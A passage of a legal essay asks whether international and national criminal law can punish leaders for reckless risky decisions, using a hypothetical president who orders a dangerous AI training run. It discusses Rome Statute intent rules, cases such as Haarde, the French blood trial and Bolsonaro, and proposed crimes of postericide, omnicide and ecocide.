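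These crimes all have a fairly demanding mental element. The person using the shields wants to protect a military target, and the person inciting genocide wants a genocide. The tribunal for Yugoslavia (ICTY) took a similar approach to the crime of terrorising civilians, which it applied to Stanislav Galić, a commander in the siege of Sarajevo. The prosecution did not have to prove that anyone was terrified. But spreading terror had to be the primary purpose of the violence, so recklessness was not enough, according to an ICTY summary of the case law. International law tends to require purpose or near-certain knowledge when it drops the requirement of harm.

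The rules on attempt follow the same pattern. Under Article 25, a person is guilty of an attempt if they take a substantial step towards a crime that then fails for reasons independent of their intentions. A president who imposes a risk but hopes that everybody survives does not meet this test if everybody does, because no intended crime has failed. Someone who completely and voluntarily gives up the criminal purpose also escapes liability for the attempt.

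The crime of aggression covers "planning" and "preparation", but the Elements of Crimes require that the act of aggression took place. A leader who spends years preparing an invasion and then calls it off hasn't committed the crime.

So Mackintosh is right that international law sometimes punishes the creation of danger, but McKinnon is right about the case that matters here, because no crime in the Rome Statute punishes a leader for recklessly endangering the general public in peacetime. However, McKinnon's claim that every crime requires intention has an exception concerning superiors.

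### A superior who should have known

Article 28 makes superiors responsible for crimes they failed to prevent or punish, with different tests for military commanders and civilians. A military commander is liable if they knew, or "should have known", that their forces were committing crimes or about to commit them. This is close to negligence, since a commander can be guilty without knowing about the crimes. A civilian superior must have known or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" the crimes, which is closer to recklessness. In both cases, the superior must also have had effective control over the people who committed the crimes and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures.

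The civilian test seems to fit a president who ignores a memo, and a president who acts as commander-in-chief of a military laboratory might even face the stricter military test. But under both tests, the information has to be about *crimes* by subordinates. The memo is about a system that may kill people, not about engineers who are about to murder them, and the president has no crime to prevent if the engineers have committed none.

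Bemba's case also shows how hard it can be to convict a superior who was far from the crimes. The judges who found that he had not intended the crimes still sent him to trial as a commander. The trial judges convicted him in 2016, and the appeal judges acquitted him on 8 June 2018, after he had spent ten years in custody. According to the ICC Forum, one ground was that the conviction went beyond the facts in the confirmed charges. The majority also thought the trial judges had not allowed enough for the limits on what he could do from another country.

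### Threatening to use nuclear weapons

A leader who keeps nuclear missiles ready to launch creates a danger and, at least in some sense, makes a threat. International law forbids some threats. In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons is ever lawful. The court answered in July 1996 in its advisory opinion *Legality of the Threat or Use of Nuclear Weapons*.

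The court held that if a particular use of force would be illegal, threatening it is illegal too. It found no treaty or custom that banned nuclear weapons completely, but held that their use would "generally" break the law of armed conflict, which among other things forbids attacks that cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians. The judges could not decide whether using them might be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival is at stake. They split seven to seven on this part, and the court's president cast the deciding vote. Three of the seven opponents voted against it because they thought nuclear weapons were unlawful in every case.

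The court declined to rule on the policy of deterrence, and it did not say that possessing nuclear weapons is an illegal threat. Possession could amount to one if a state signalled that it was ready to use force unlawfully. That test covers an ultimatum fairly well but doesn't easily cover a false alarm. During the false alarm of September 1983, the officer on duty and his superiors were not threatening anyone, though the danger may have been greater than in many deliberate threats.

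Some governments also argued that a nuclear exchange was so likely to escalate that no nuclear response could be proportionate. The court replied that it didn't need to quantify such risks. It only told states to bear in mind the "profound risks" of nuclear weapons when they judged whether a response was proportionate, which left the governments that owned the weapons to weigh those risks themselves.

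The opinion is advisory and concerns states, so it does not make a leader criminally responsible. A threat that breaks the UN Charter is not the crime of aggression if no force follows. The Statute also has no separate crime of using nuclear weapons. Mexico proposed one in 2009, but the members have not adopted it. A nuclear attack could still be a war crime under the ordinary rules on civilians, but keeping the missiles on alert could not.

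### The president at 1, 10 and 99 percent

Assume now that the training run does kill a million people, and that the only thing in doubt is what the president believed beforehand.

At a 1 percent risk, the president lacks the intent that Article 30 requires. The president's conduct would probably not meet the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard for orders either, since its appeal judges rejected the idea that any risk, "however low", is enough for liability. A prosecutor could try the *Stakić* formula and argue that the president showed manifest indifference to human life. But the president asked for advice and expected the run to be safe, which is some evidence against indifference. Many people would think a 1 percent chance of a million deaths is outrageous, but the test does not take that into account.

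A 10 percent chance of deaths still clearly falls short of the ICC's standard, because nobody would say that such an unlikely outcome will happen in the ordinary course of events. The looser standards are harder to apply. The Yugoslavia tribunal never put a number on "substantial likelihood". The Australian test requires death or serious injury to be probable, so 10 percent falls short. A German judge might well consider a 10 percent possibility "not completely remote". The judge would then ask whether the president had come to terms with the deaths or seriously trusted that they would not happen, and presidents are usually careful to leave evidence of such trust.

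When the deaths are 99 percent likely, the president is in much the same position as the man with the bomb. Not wanting the deaths is no defence, and the mental element of murder is probably satisfied. The prosecutor would still have to prove an attack directed against civilians. The prosecutor could argue that a government that knowingly kills a million people to obtain a technology has adopted their deaths as part of its policy. The defence would answer that the civilians were never the target. Both arguments are reasonable, but the strict reading that Article 22 requires favours the defence. If the run unexpectedly ended safely, the prosecutor would have to charge an attempt, and the judges would have to decide whether someone can attempt a killing they foresaw but did not want.

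Article 30 depends on what the president believed. It is not satisfied if the true chance was 99 percent but the president sincerely believed a second team of advisers who put it at 1 percent. A leader who avoids reading the memo may be even harder to convict, because Article 30 requires actual awareness. Article 28, by contrast, penalises a civilian superior who disregards clear information about subordinates' crimes.

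The standard also ignores how many people might die. Compare two orders:

- One is 99 percent likely to kill ten people, an expected toll of about ten.
- The other is 10 percent likely to kill a million, an expected toll of 100,000.

Under Article 30, a court can treat the ten deaths as intended but not the million. This is a sensible way to separate murderers from careless people, which is the purpose of the law of intent, but a poor way to rank decisions by how dangerous they are.

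A prosecutor might try to get around the problem by combining risks. If a president approved fifty laboratory projects, each with an independent 10 percent chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 99.5 percent. Lubanga's judges did consider what would follow from a plan that his group carried out over a long period. But his plan was to build one army, and recruiting children was part of how he built it. Fifty unrelated projects are much harder to describe as a single plan, and a court would be taking a large step if it convicted someone of murder based on their combined risk.

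### Crimes committed with AI

Most recent legal writing on AI and international crimes is about a different problem. Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, discusses four imaginary people:

- a cyberwarfare specialist who corrupts an enemy's targeting data so that its weapons hit hospitals;
- a general who deploys an autonomous weapon despite knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters;
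- an engineer who builds a social media algorithm to spread incitement against a minority;
- an intelligence officer who oversees a profiling system that the government later uses to round people up.

The specialist's case is easy. Coco compares the weapon to a gun and the specialist to the person who pulls the trigger. The general's case is harder and more like the president's, because both were warned and neither wants the victims harmed. Coco thinks the general could be guilty of the war crime of attacking civilians under the Yugoslavia tribunal's case law, which requires only recklessness. At the ICC, the prosecutor would again have to prove near certainty.

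Coco distinguishes crimes committed *with* AI from those committed *by* AI, where a system acts unpredictably and no human had a guilty mind. Coco rejects some scholars' suggestion of punishing the machine, mainly because it has no intentions and cannot experience punishment. Finding the responsible human is often hard too, because programmers, companies, officers and politicians may each contribute a part, and none of them may understand the whole system. The less anyone understands what a system will do, the harder it is to prove under Article 30 that a leader knew.

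Lawyers have proposed several ways to close the gap. Coco considers liability for negligence, which could reach people who deploy a system without adequate testing. He also reports Christine Carpenter's proposal for strict liability (guilt without proof of intent or even carelessness) for "ultrahazardous" AI-enabled attacks. Either would be a big change, because international criminal law has deliberately kept its threshold for liability high.

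In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) want judges to adapt existing rules. Their main examples are Lavender and Gospel, systems that Israel's army has used in Gaza to suggest targets. A human formally approves each strike, but people under time pressure tend to accept what a computer recommends. Scharf and Bazzy propose to treat such a system as a "digital subordinate" and to hold the people in charge of it responsible as commanders, including developers and procurement officers as well as officers in the field.

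Article 28 accepts carelessness as a basis for liability more readily than any other part of the Statute, which makes the idea attractive. But it holds commanders responsible for crimes that their forces or subordinates commit, and a program without a mind cannot commit a crime that requires intent. Coco similarly objects to the theory that a commander who uses an AI system commits a crime "through another person", because the system is a tool, not a person. Because of Article 22, the ICC's members would probably have to amend the Statute before its judges could adopt the idea, though national courts may have more freedom to do so.

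None of these proposals would do much about the president's laboratory. They start from an atrocity or an unlawful attack and deal with which humans should be held responsible for it. If the new system accidentally causes a million deaths in peacetime, a prosecutor who treats it as the president's digital subordinate must still identify a crime that the subordinate committed. Lowering the mental standard to negligence wouldn't solve this, because the required war or attack would still be missing. Prosecuting a leader who orders a massacre and uses AI to carry it out requires no new doctrine, since the order is already a crime.

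If the president's laboratory finishes its work safely and the army then uses the system to choose targets in a war, the rules on war crimes apply to the people who use it. The engineers' warnings may become evidence of what the president knew, but the original order to build the system would still not be a crime.

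## Have national courts punished leaders for reckless decisions?

Most countries have crimes of negligence or endangerment, which the Rome Statute lacks. Their courts convict drivers, doctors and employers of these crimes, and the immunity that protects leaders from foreign courts does not apply at home. A few countries have used these laws to prosecute former ministers and prime ministers after a disaster. Some of those cases ended in conviction, but very few in punishment. Judges have mostly avoided deciding whether the leader should have taken the risk.

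### Geir Haarde and Iceland's banks

Iceland's three largest banks collapsed in October 2008, and Prime Minister Geir Haarde's government resigned the following January. An inquiry concluded in 2010 that Haarde and two of his ministers had been negligent in the face of the danger, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Haarde v. Iceland* (2017). A parliamentary committee proposed to prosecute those three and the former foreign minister, Ingibjörg Sólrún Gísladóttir. Parliament voted on each separately, and it charged Haarde by 33 votes to 30 but narrowly voted against charging the others.

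In Iceland, a special Court of Impeachment tries ministers for official acts. It had never sat before, according to DW's *Iceland ex-PM mostly cleared* (2012). Seven of its fifteen judges were professional lawyers, and the other eight were lay people chosen by parliament.

Prosecutors based most of the charges on a 1963 law that comes close to creating an endangerment offence for politicians. Under it, a minister commits a crime by doing something that foreseeably puts the state's fortunes at risk, even if no other law forbids it, or by failing to do something that could avert such a danger. The minister must have acted intentionally or with gross negligence, and the maximum sentence is two years in prison.

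| Count | What Haarde allegedly failed to do in 2008 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | Respond to a major danger that he knew or should have known about | Dismissed before trial as too vague |
| 1.2 | Have the government analyse the financial risk to the state | Dismissed before trial as too vague |
| 1.3 | Make sure that a government working group on financial stability produced results | Unanimous acquittal |
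| 1.4 | Get the banks to shrink, for instance by moving a headquarters abroad | Unanimous acquittal |
| 1.5 | Make sure that one bank moved its British savings accounts, called Icesave, into a subsidiary | Unanimous acquittal |
| 2 | Hold cabinet meetings about the danger | Conviction, nine votes to six |

The court gave its verdict on 23 April 2012. The judges who convicted Haarde found that the danger was already serious in February 2008 and that he must have been aware of it. The court acquitted him on three charges, mainly because the prosecution had not shown that the missing measures could have averted the danger or reduced it considerably. The judges also thought that some of what the prosecution expected of him was not part of his job.

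Count 2 did not require proof of causation, because under the 1963 law a minister who neglects a constitutional duty is guilty whatever the consequences. Article 17 of Iceland's constitution provides for cabinet meetings on "important government matters". The judges went through the minutes of 52 meetings and found that the cabinet had discussed the danger only in the last four, from 30 September. Haarde argued that a leak could have started a run on the banks. The court replied that cabinet meetings are confidential for that kind of reason, and called his failure gross carelessness.

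Haarde received no punishment, and the state paid his legal costs. He called the verdict absurd and said the judges had felt pressured to convict him of something, however minor, to protect the politicians who had charged him, according to International Business Times' *Ex-Iceland PM Haarde Guilty In Banking Crisis Case, But Won't Face Jail*.

He then complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the trial had been unfair and the law too vague. In November 2017 the judges rejected the complaint about the trial unanimously and the complaint about the law by six votes to one. They accepted that party preferences may have influenced parliament's vote, but found that the conviction rested on "an objective legal obligation" and on evidence from the minutes.

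The dissenting judge, Krzysztof Wojtyczek, did not think Article 17 clearly required a prime minister to call a meeting on every important matter. He added that what matters to citizens is "whether proper decisions have been taken", not whether ministers discussed them. The conviction was about how Haarde governed, and no court found that he should have made the banks smaller.

### Contaminated blood in France

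In the mid-1980s French hospitals gave patients blood infected with HIV. Critics accused the government of holding up an American screening test so that a French company, Diagnostics Pasteur, could catch up. Screening of donations became compulsory on 1 August 1985.

Former prime minister Laurent Fabius, former social affairs minister Georgina Dufoix, and Edmond Hervé, her former junior minister for health, went on trial in February 1999 for manslaughter and bodily harm through negligence. The Court of Justice of the Republic, which tries French ministers for official acts, heard the case with three professional judges and twelve members of parliament. A conviction required a causal link between the ministers' carelessness and harm to particular victims, but not proof that they had foreseen the infections.

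Le Monde's *Sang : Fabius et Dufoix relaxés, Hervé condamné* (1999) reconstructed the deliberations. The judges acquitted Fabius by twelve votes to three and Dufoix by ten votes to five. They found Fabius's decision on screening quick and reasonable.

They convicted Hervé by eight votes to seven, over two of the seven cases before them:

- Sarah Malik's mother had a transfusion in April 1985. Nobody called her back for a test, and in 1988 she passed the virus to her daughter, who died in 1991.
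- Sylvie Rouy caught the virus on 2 August 1985, the day after screening became compulsory, from blood that a donor had given in July and nobody had tested.

The majority thought Hervé should have had transfusion patients recalled and should have ordered tests on blood already in storage. In both cases he failed to carry a policy through, and each failure was linked to an identifiable patient. The three judges who were doctors objected that the hospital and the doctors involved were mainly to blame.

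The court's president had also suggested that a minister might be responsible for subordinates much as an employer is. Under that theory, a head of government could be guilty of almost any fatal mistake in the civil service. The members of parliament quickly saw this implication, and the court went back to Hervé's own negligence.

Three judges wanted a suspended prison sentence for Hervé, but the other twelve voted for no penalty. The court explained that years of scandal had already deprived him of the presumption of innocence, according to *French HIV-tainted blood trial* (Ingram, 1999).

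### The French inquiry into Covid-19

French law has a general endangerment offence that does not require anyone to be hurt. A person commits it by exposing others to an immediate risk of death or serious injury through a clearly deliberate breach of a specific safety duty. The duty must come from a statute or regulation.

In July 2020 French investigating judges opened a case against Édouard Philippe, who had just stepped down as prime minister, his former health minister Agnès Buzyn, and her successor Olivier Véran. Doctors, trade unions and members of the public had complained about the government's handling of the pandemic, alleging that it had failed to stockpile masks despite expert advice in May 2019, ordered equipment late, delayed the lockdown and gone ahead with local elections. The judges first investigated the offence of deliberately failing to fight a disaster. In September 2021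 they formally charged Buzyn with a different offence, endangering others.

The Court of Cassation annulled that charge on 20 January 2023. In the Cour de cassation's *Arrêt n° 664 B+R* (2023), the judges held that the duty must be objective, immediately perceptible and clearly applicable, with no room for the person's own judgement. They then examined each text that the investigators had relied on:

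- one only set a general goal of protecting health;
- another described in general terms how a public agency buys and stores supplies at the minister's request;
- a third allowed the minister to take emergency measures but did not require any;
- the rest defined which matters a health minister is responsible for.

None of the legal provisions cited against Buzyn imposed a specific safety duty on her, so the case failed before any court had to decide what she knew or whether different decisions would have saved lives.

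The investigators finished their work in November 2024 without charging anyone else, Le Quotidien du Médecin reported. All three politicians were then assisted witnesses, a more favourable status than being under charge. Euronews (2025) reported that all three were cleared in July 2025. The disaster offence was probably always a poor fit, because it punishes a deliberate failure to act, and the complaints were largely that the government had acted too late.

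The ruling on Buzyn makes it harder to use endangerment law against leaders. Safety rules for a factory manager tend to be specific, such as a requirement to fit a guard on a machine. The law gives a minister broad powers and discretion over how to use them, and a head of government usually has even more discretion. If the president in the example governed under French law, the advisers' memo would not count as a safety duty, however alarming it was. A regulation forbidding any training run until an independent laboratory had tested the system might well count, but parliament would have to pass it, or the government impose it on itself, before the president gave the order.

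### Brazil's pandemic inquiry

Jair Bolsonaro, Brazil's president from 2019 to 2022, opposed lockdowns and promoted an ineffective drug during the pandemic, and his government was slow to buy vaccines. On 26 October 2021 a Senate committee of inquiry voted seven to four to adopt a final report that asked prosecutors to charge him and dozens of others, according to Congresso em Foco's *CPI aprova relatório que pede o indiciamento de Bolsonaro e mais 79* (2021).

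The report proposed charging Bolsonaro with nine crimes. According to Tudo em Dia, these included ordinary offences, offences for which Congress can impeach a president, and crimes against humanity under the Rome Statute. Cleber Toledo reported that the committee's rapporteur had also considered genocide of indigenous peoples but dropped it after other senators objected.

Each crime would have needed different proof. The most serious ordinary offence was causing an epidemic that results in death, which the Brazilian code defines as spreading germs. The senators argued that the government had wanted the population to reach immunity through infection, but a prosecutor would still have to show that Bolsonaro's conduct spread the virus and caused deaths, when the virus was already spreading independently. Another proposed crime, *prevaricação*, is closer to Haarde's offence. It covers an official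 who delays or neglects a duty for personal reasons, so the prosecutor would have to prove the duty and the motive, but not that anyone died.

A Senate inquiry can only recommend charges. While Bolsonaro was in office, the prosecutor general he had appointed decided whether to bring them, and in 2022 the prosecutor general's office asked the Supreme Court to close several of the resulting investigations. On 18 September 2025, almost four years after the report, Justice Flávio Dino ordered a police inquiry into its findings and gave the police 60 days, according to Cavalcante (2025), in *CPI da Covid*. By then, no court had ruled on Bolsonaro's handling of the pandemic. A week earlier, the Supreme Court had sentenced him to more than 27 years in prison for plotting a coup, a crime that requires intent.

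### Presidents with immunity at home

Some constitutions protect leaders from their own country's courts. The French inquiry could investigate the prime minister but not President Emmanuel Macron, because Article 67 of the constitution exempts presidents from liability for official acts, even after they leave office. The exceptions are removal by parliament and trial at the ICC.

The United States had no settled rule until 1 July 2024, when the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. United States*. Prosecutors had charged Donald Trump with crimes connected to his attempt to overturn the 2020 election. By six votes to three, the court divided a president's conduct into three categories:

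1. For acts within the president's core constitutional powers, such as pardons, a former president has absolute immunity from prosecution.
2. For all other official acts, immunity is at least presumed. Prosecutors can overcome the presumption only by showing that a prosecution would pose no danger of intruding on the authority and functions of the executive branch.
3. For unofficial acts there is no immunity.

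Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a president who feared prison might become too cautious to govern well. Many people, though, would want a president to be more cautious in decisions about risk. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned that a president who ordered a Navy unit to assassinate a political rival would now be immune. Prosecutors dropped the case against Trump after he won the 2024 election.

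An American president who ordered a government laboratory to train a dangerous system would almost certainly be performing an official act. If the laboratory belonged to the armed forces, the president might even claim a core power as commander-in-chief. Courts cannot examine the president's motives when deciding whether an act is official, so proof that the president wanted the system ready before an election would not help a prosecutor much. The ruling does not bind the ICC or foreign courts, but American courts, which have the best access to the evidence, would probably never hear the case.

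### Are these trials about policy?

The usual objection to all these cases is that they turn political disagreements into crimes. Voters can remove a government that takes bad risks, and the next government should not be able to jail its predecessor for having different priorities. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly declared in a 2013 resolution, which the European Court of Human Rights quoted in Haarde's case, that criminal proceedings "should not be used to penalise political mistakes or disagreements". Even the prosecutors in the blood trial asked for acquittals and, according to the newspaper report *Procès du sang : l’énorme malentendu*, complained that the procedure had confused political with criminal responsibility.

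The votes give the objection some support. Eight Social Democrats in Iceland's parliament voted to prosecute some ministers but not others. All eight voted to prosecute Haarde, who led another party, but only four voted to prosecute Gísladóttir, their own former leader. In France, all five left-wing judges voted to acquit Hervé, a Socialist. One right-wing judge told Le Monde that acquitting everybody would have made the judges look like accomplices. Dino, who revived the Brazilian case, had been a minister under the president who defeated Bolsonaro.

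One reply is that a court can judge procedure and ignored warnings rather than the policy itself. It can ask whether the leader consulted the people the law required, passed on what the experts had written and carried out the safety steps already in force. Judges can answer these questions from minutes and memos, without much hindsight, and need not decide how large a banking system should be or whether a new technology is worth a 10 percent chance of disaster. In its resolution, the Parliamentary Assembly leaves room for this approach by accepting that politicians should answer for criminal acts and omissions in office.

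The reply is convincing about procedure, as the minutes in Haarde's case show, but weaker about warnings. Buzyn's accusers pointed to expert advice that the government had not followed, but the Court of Cassation required a specific legal duty. A warning can prove what a leader knew, but the leader only has to follow it if a law requires it.

A narrow charge does not keep politics out of the decision to prosecute, either. In 2017 Thailand's Supreme Court sentenced Yingluck Shinawatra, a former prime minister who had already fled the country, to five years in prison over a rice subsidy scheme. The judges faulted her for failing to stop fraudulent sales she knew about, not for the subsidy itself. But the army had overthrown her government in 2014 and was still in power, so many Thais saw the trial as political.

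A careful leader could also easily satisfy a purely procedural rule. Under a duty like Haarde's, a president who hid the advisers' memo from the cabinet could be convicted, but one who discussed it with the ministers and then ordered the training run would have complied, even though the danger to everyone else would be the same. The meeting might still matter, because some ministers might object, resign or tell the public.

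## What new crimes of endangerment have been proposed?

The prosecutors in Iceland and France had to use existing offences. At the ICC, the narrow definitions of the crimes make it harder to prosecute a leader for taking a risk, as does Article 30, which usually requires near certainty of the harm. Governments could remove these obstacles by agreeing on a new international crime. Catriona McKinnon's "postericide" would punish people who put humanity in danger of near extinction. "Omnicide" would punish the deliberate destruction of humanity. "Ecocide", which would punish severe damage to the environment, has advanced furthest, as three governments have formally proposed adding it to the Rome Statute.

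### Postericide and extinction mechanisms

McKinnon defines postericide as "intentional or reckless conduct fit to bring about the near extinction of humanity". Conduct is "fit" if it is of a kind that could cause near extinction, so a prosecutor could press charges before anyone died.

"Near extinction" can't be defined by population size alone. Our species may once have numbered only 2,000 to 5,000 without being about to disappear, while eight billion people would be close to extinction if a physics experiment were going to destroy the planet tomorrow. McKinnon therefore looks at what is happening to the population. She calls a process an extinction mechanism if it would wipe out humanity by continuing, whether gradually or all at once. Someone commits postericide by starting such a mechanism or making an existing one worse.

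McKinnon bases the crime on the harm to people who would live through a collapse, without reliable food, health or physical safety and with no prospect of getting them back. She calls what they would lose "human security" and treats it as a public good that everyone shares. She is reluctant to call it an individual right, because humanity would also approach extinction if most people freely chose to have no children, and she does not want to conclude that they had violated anyone's rights. She does not base the crime on the badness of extinction itself, and doubts that international criminal law is meant to protect things like the growth of knowledge. The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the loss of all future experience and discovery as one reason why a war that killed everyone would be far worse than one that killed 99 percent.

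The mental element is intention or recklessness. A leader would be guilty if they wanted to endanger people, which McKinnon calls attacking them, or if they went ahead knowing the danger was unjustified, which McKinnon calls endangering them.

### Setting probability aside

Nobody can say how much a given decision raises the chance of extinction. McKinnon's answer comes from the philosopher Henry Shue, who argues that above some minimal likelihood, people should ignore probability if three conditions hold:

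- the possible losses are massive;
- the likelihood is significant even without a number, because people understand well how the losses would come about and the conditions for them are building up;
- prevention does not cost too much, given the size of the losses and the other things people need to spend money on.

Climate change meets the condition about likelihood fairly well. Scientists have long understood the greenhouse effect, and anyone can look up how much carbon dioxide has accumulated. AI meets the condition less well, and McKinnon puts it among the technological dangers for which there is much less evidence or reliable theory. Researchers disagree about how a system might escape human control and about whether the conditions for that are building up. On a strict reading of Shue, a court could disregard probability for a president who expands coal burning but not for one who orders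 a dangerous training run, because people understand the training run less well.

McKinnon does not discuss the burdens of prevention through criminal law, so she leaves that condition open. It could be the most contested of the three conditions for AI, because a government that pauses AI development while its rival continues may consider the burden very high.

### The drunk-driving analogy

McKinnon compares postericide to drunk driving. A prosecutor only has to show that the driver's blood alcohol was over the limit, not that this driver was likely to hit someone on this road, because the law treats all driving over the limit as dangerous. For postericide, the prosecutor would show that the leader's conduct was of a type that starts or worsens an extinction mechanism.

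One weakness of the analogy is that legislators had accident data when they chose the limit. In the early 1960s Robert Borkenstein and colleagues tested the breath of almost 6,000 drivers who had crashed in Grand Rapids, Michigan, and of more than 7,000 others who drove past the same places. The risk of a crash rose steeply above a blood alcohol level of about 0.08 percent, the limit that Britain adopted in 1967. People could argue about whether 0.08 was too lenient, but they knew how the risk changed with blood alcohol level.

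No such curve can exist for extinction, because nobody would be left to record the data. Data on smaller disasters don't help much. The world has gone 81 years without a nuclear war, but if the risk were the same every year, that record would be compatible, at the 95 percent confidence level, with an annual risk as high as 3.6 percent. McKinnon cites the Stern Review, a 2006 British government report on the economics of climate change, which used an extinction probability of 0.1 percent a year. Over a century that comes to 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. But the annual figure was an assumption for an economic model, and it would be unfair to imprison a defendant for exceeding it.

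McKinnon also mentions dangerous driving, which may be the better comparison. British courts judge that offence by what a competent and careful driver would do, without needing to put a number on the risk. But judges know what careful driving looks like because they see it every day. No one has comparable experience of what care looks like when a decision risks extinction, and governments that have taken such risks mostly think they were careful.

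### How much risk should be a crime?

The drafters of a treaty could try to state the criminal level of risk directly. The obvious ways of doing this all have problems:

- They could set a minimum probability, such as a 1 percent chance of a million deaths. The rule would be clear on paper, but experts on AI disagree by much more than a factor of ten, and each side at a trial would call the experts who suited it.
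- They could set a maximum for expected deaths. A 0.1 percent chance of killing all eight billion people has an expected toll of eight million, so a small chance of extinction would count, as McKinnon wants. But many ordinary decisions in a large country, such as raising a speed limit, also have a high expected toll, so judges would have to weigh benefits too.
- They could use a phrase like "substantial likelihood" and leave the rest to judges. Leaders could then not know in advance where the line was.
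- They could ban specific conduct that inspectors can measure, such as certain experiments outside a secure laboratory. This is the closest equivalent of a drink-driving limit, but somebody has to choose the list and keep it up to date.

Disagreement among experts also makes recklessness harder to prove. If half of a president's advisers put the chance of disaster at 20 percent and half at 0.1 percent, a president who sincerely believes the lower estimate may not be aware of any unjustified risk. A treaty could require leaders to have reasonable grounds for preferring the lower estimate, but that would punish negligence, and McKinnon's definition requires at least recklessness.

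### The president who leaves a climate treaty

McKinnon's main example, which she wrote before Donald Trump won the 2016 election, is a businessman with no political record who becomes president of the United States. He thinks climate change is a Chinese hoax and announces that the country will leave the Paris Agreement. China then leaves too, the treaty becomes ineffective, and later generations live in a world 7°C warmer.

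She does not try to settle who in this story is guilty, or of what. The president may well be innocent under her own definition, because recklessness requires awareness of the danger and he sincerely believes there is none. An aide who knew the science and helped anyway would be easier to convict. The crime would apply to the president only if it covered people who refuse to look at evidence, which again means setting a lower standard than recklessness or broadening its definition.

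The prosecutor would have to show that the withdrawal made an extinction mechanism worse, though not that it caused the warming. In the hypothetical case, much of that effect came through China's reaction. When the United States actually left the Paris Agreement in November 2020, China did not follow. (The United States rejoined three months later and left again in January 2026.) The treaty also allows its members to withdraw, so the president would be on trial for using a legal right.

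Her other example fits the definition better. By 2100, a company is cooling the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, while governments that promised to give up fossil fuels have barely reduced their emissions. A financial crash destroys the company, the spraying stops, and temperatures rise sharply. Leaders could know beforehand that a sudden stop would be disastrous and that each further year of emissions would make it worse. This looks much more like recklessness, although the decisions are spread over fifty years and many governments.

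### Does postericide belong in international law?

A country could make postericide a crime in its own law, but McKinnon argues that it belongs in international criminal law, drawing on several theories of what that law is for.

Larry May thinks that two conditions must be met to justify trying someone for a crime against humanity. The state must have failed to protect people's physical security or basic subsistence, and the crime must harm humanity as a whole. He thinks a crime harms humanity when attackers choose their victims for a characteristic such as ethnicity and ignore them as individuals. Postericide does not meet the second condition, because it endangers everyone regardless of who they are.

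McKinnon drops the test. She agrees with Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman that the Nazis harmed the humanity of their Jewish victims, which is not the same as harming humanity. This is a reasonable criticism of May, but it's odd that she needs it, because if any crime harms humanity as a group, one that nearly destroys the group does. She might do better to keep May's idea of harm to humanity and reject only his view that such harm has to come through a smaller group. May himself allows for possible exceptions and gives Hiroshima as an example.

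Altman and Wellman argue that international courts may step in when a state commits or permits widespread or systematic violations of basic rights, just as outsiders may step in when parents fail to give their children what they owe them. McKinnon argues that a danger of near extinction counts as widespread because it undermines the security of everyone's rights. But undermining the security of a right is not obviously the same as violating it. If the training run ends safely, no one has lost their life, and McKinnon concedes that it is debatable whether individuals can have a right to a public good like security.

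She could make more use of the comparison with parents, because social workers can remove a toddler from parents who leave it beside a swimming pool, even if it hasn't been harmed. But the theory concerns what a state owes its own citizens, and the people endangered by a president's laboratory are mostly foreigners, whom the president never had a parent's duty to look after.

Antony Duff's theory suits an endangerment offence best. He sees a criminal trial as a community calling one of its members to account for a public wrong. On this theory, an act can be a public wrong without injuring anyone, as drunk driving can. At the international level, the community is humanity. McKinnon suggests that leaders might answer for endangering future people either to those people or to people alive now, who owe it to one another to preserve just institutions for later generations.

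The difficulty is that a community normally decides which risks it will tolerate through its own political process. A national parliament sets the drink-driving limit, for example, and voters can replace its members. There is no world legislature to set such limits for humanity, and governments disagree about nuclear deterrence, coal and AI. A court could still express a shared judgement about extreme cases, such as starting a nuclear war for personal gain, but in most real cases it would have to choose an acceptable level of risk for people who have never agreed on one.

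McKinnon's proposal seems to have drawn few direct replies since 2017, perhaps because governments have never taken it up. McKinnon herself raised the practical worries that a new crime might weaken an already fragile legal system, and that people engaged in postericidal conduct might hide it better, which could increase the danger.

In a later interview with The New Institute, a research centre in Hamburg, she said that making postericide an offence might not be "the real prize". She pointed out that most organisers of genocide never face the ICC, yet the idea of genocide has changed how people think about mass killing, and said postericide might do the same. Most of the problems of proof matter less to this more modest aim, but achieving it would not bind a leader in any of the legal senses.

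She also said that some people should answer for the actions of large collectives, such as companies. A head of government would be an obvious candidate. The judges in France's contaminated blood trial backed away from a similar idea.

### Omnicide

Supporters of a crime of omnicide, the intentional destruction of humanity, want a separate convention against it. They argue that new technologies with both peaceful and harmful uses could soon let many states, and even small groups, attempt it. Existing crimes do not fully cover such an act. The law against genocide, for instance, protects only certain kinds of group, which do not include humanity as a whole.

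Guilt depends on what the accused wants, so nobody has to decide how much risk is criminal. A cult that breeds a virus to kill everyone would be guilty even if the virus turned out to be harmless. In practice, the crime would have to cover attempts and preparation, because nobody would be left to hold a trial if an attack succeeded.

The same requirement excludes almost every head of state. Presidents who keep nuclear missiles on alert want to deter an attack, and those who fund virus research want better vaccines. Even a leader who ordered a full nuclear strike would probably want to destroy only one enemy. The definition might still cover that leader if "intent" included results the leader knew were virtually certain, as it does under Article 30, and if the leader's scientists had said that smoke from burning cities would end farming everywhere. It would not if drafters copied the definition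 of genocide and required the destruction of humanity to be the leader's aim.

### The 2021 definition of ecocide

The word "ecocide" dates from the 1970s, when critics of the Vietnam War used it for the American destruction of forests and crops with herbicides. In November 2020 the Stop Ecocide Foundation brought together 12 lawyers to define the crime for the Rome Statute, according to the campaign report *Ecocide Law and Climate Change* (2023). Philippe Sands and Dior Fall Sow chaired the panel, which published its definition in June 2021. Mackintosh, the panel's deputy co-chair, has explained most of the definition's clauses.

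| Words of the definition | What they mean | What they do for a prosecution over risk |
|---|---|---|
| "unlawful or wanton acts" | The act breaks a national or international law, or its likely damage is out of proportion to its benefits | A lawful decision can still be a crime |
| "with knowledge that there is a substantial likelihood" | The accused knows that the damage is a real prospect | Replaces the near certainty of Article 30 |
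| "severe" damage | Very serious harm to any part of the environment, which can include grave effects on human life or on resources | Always required |
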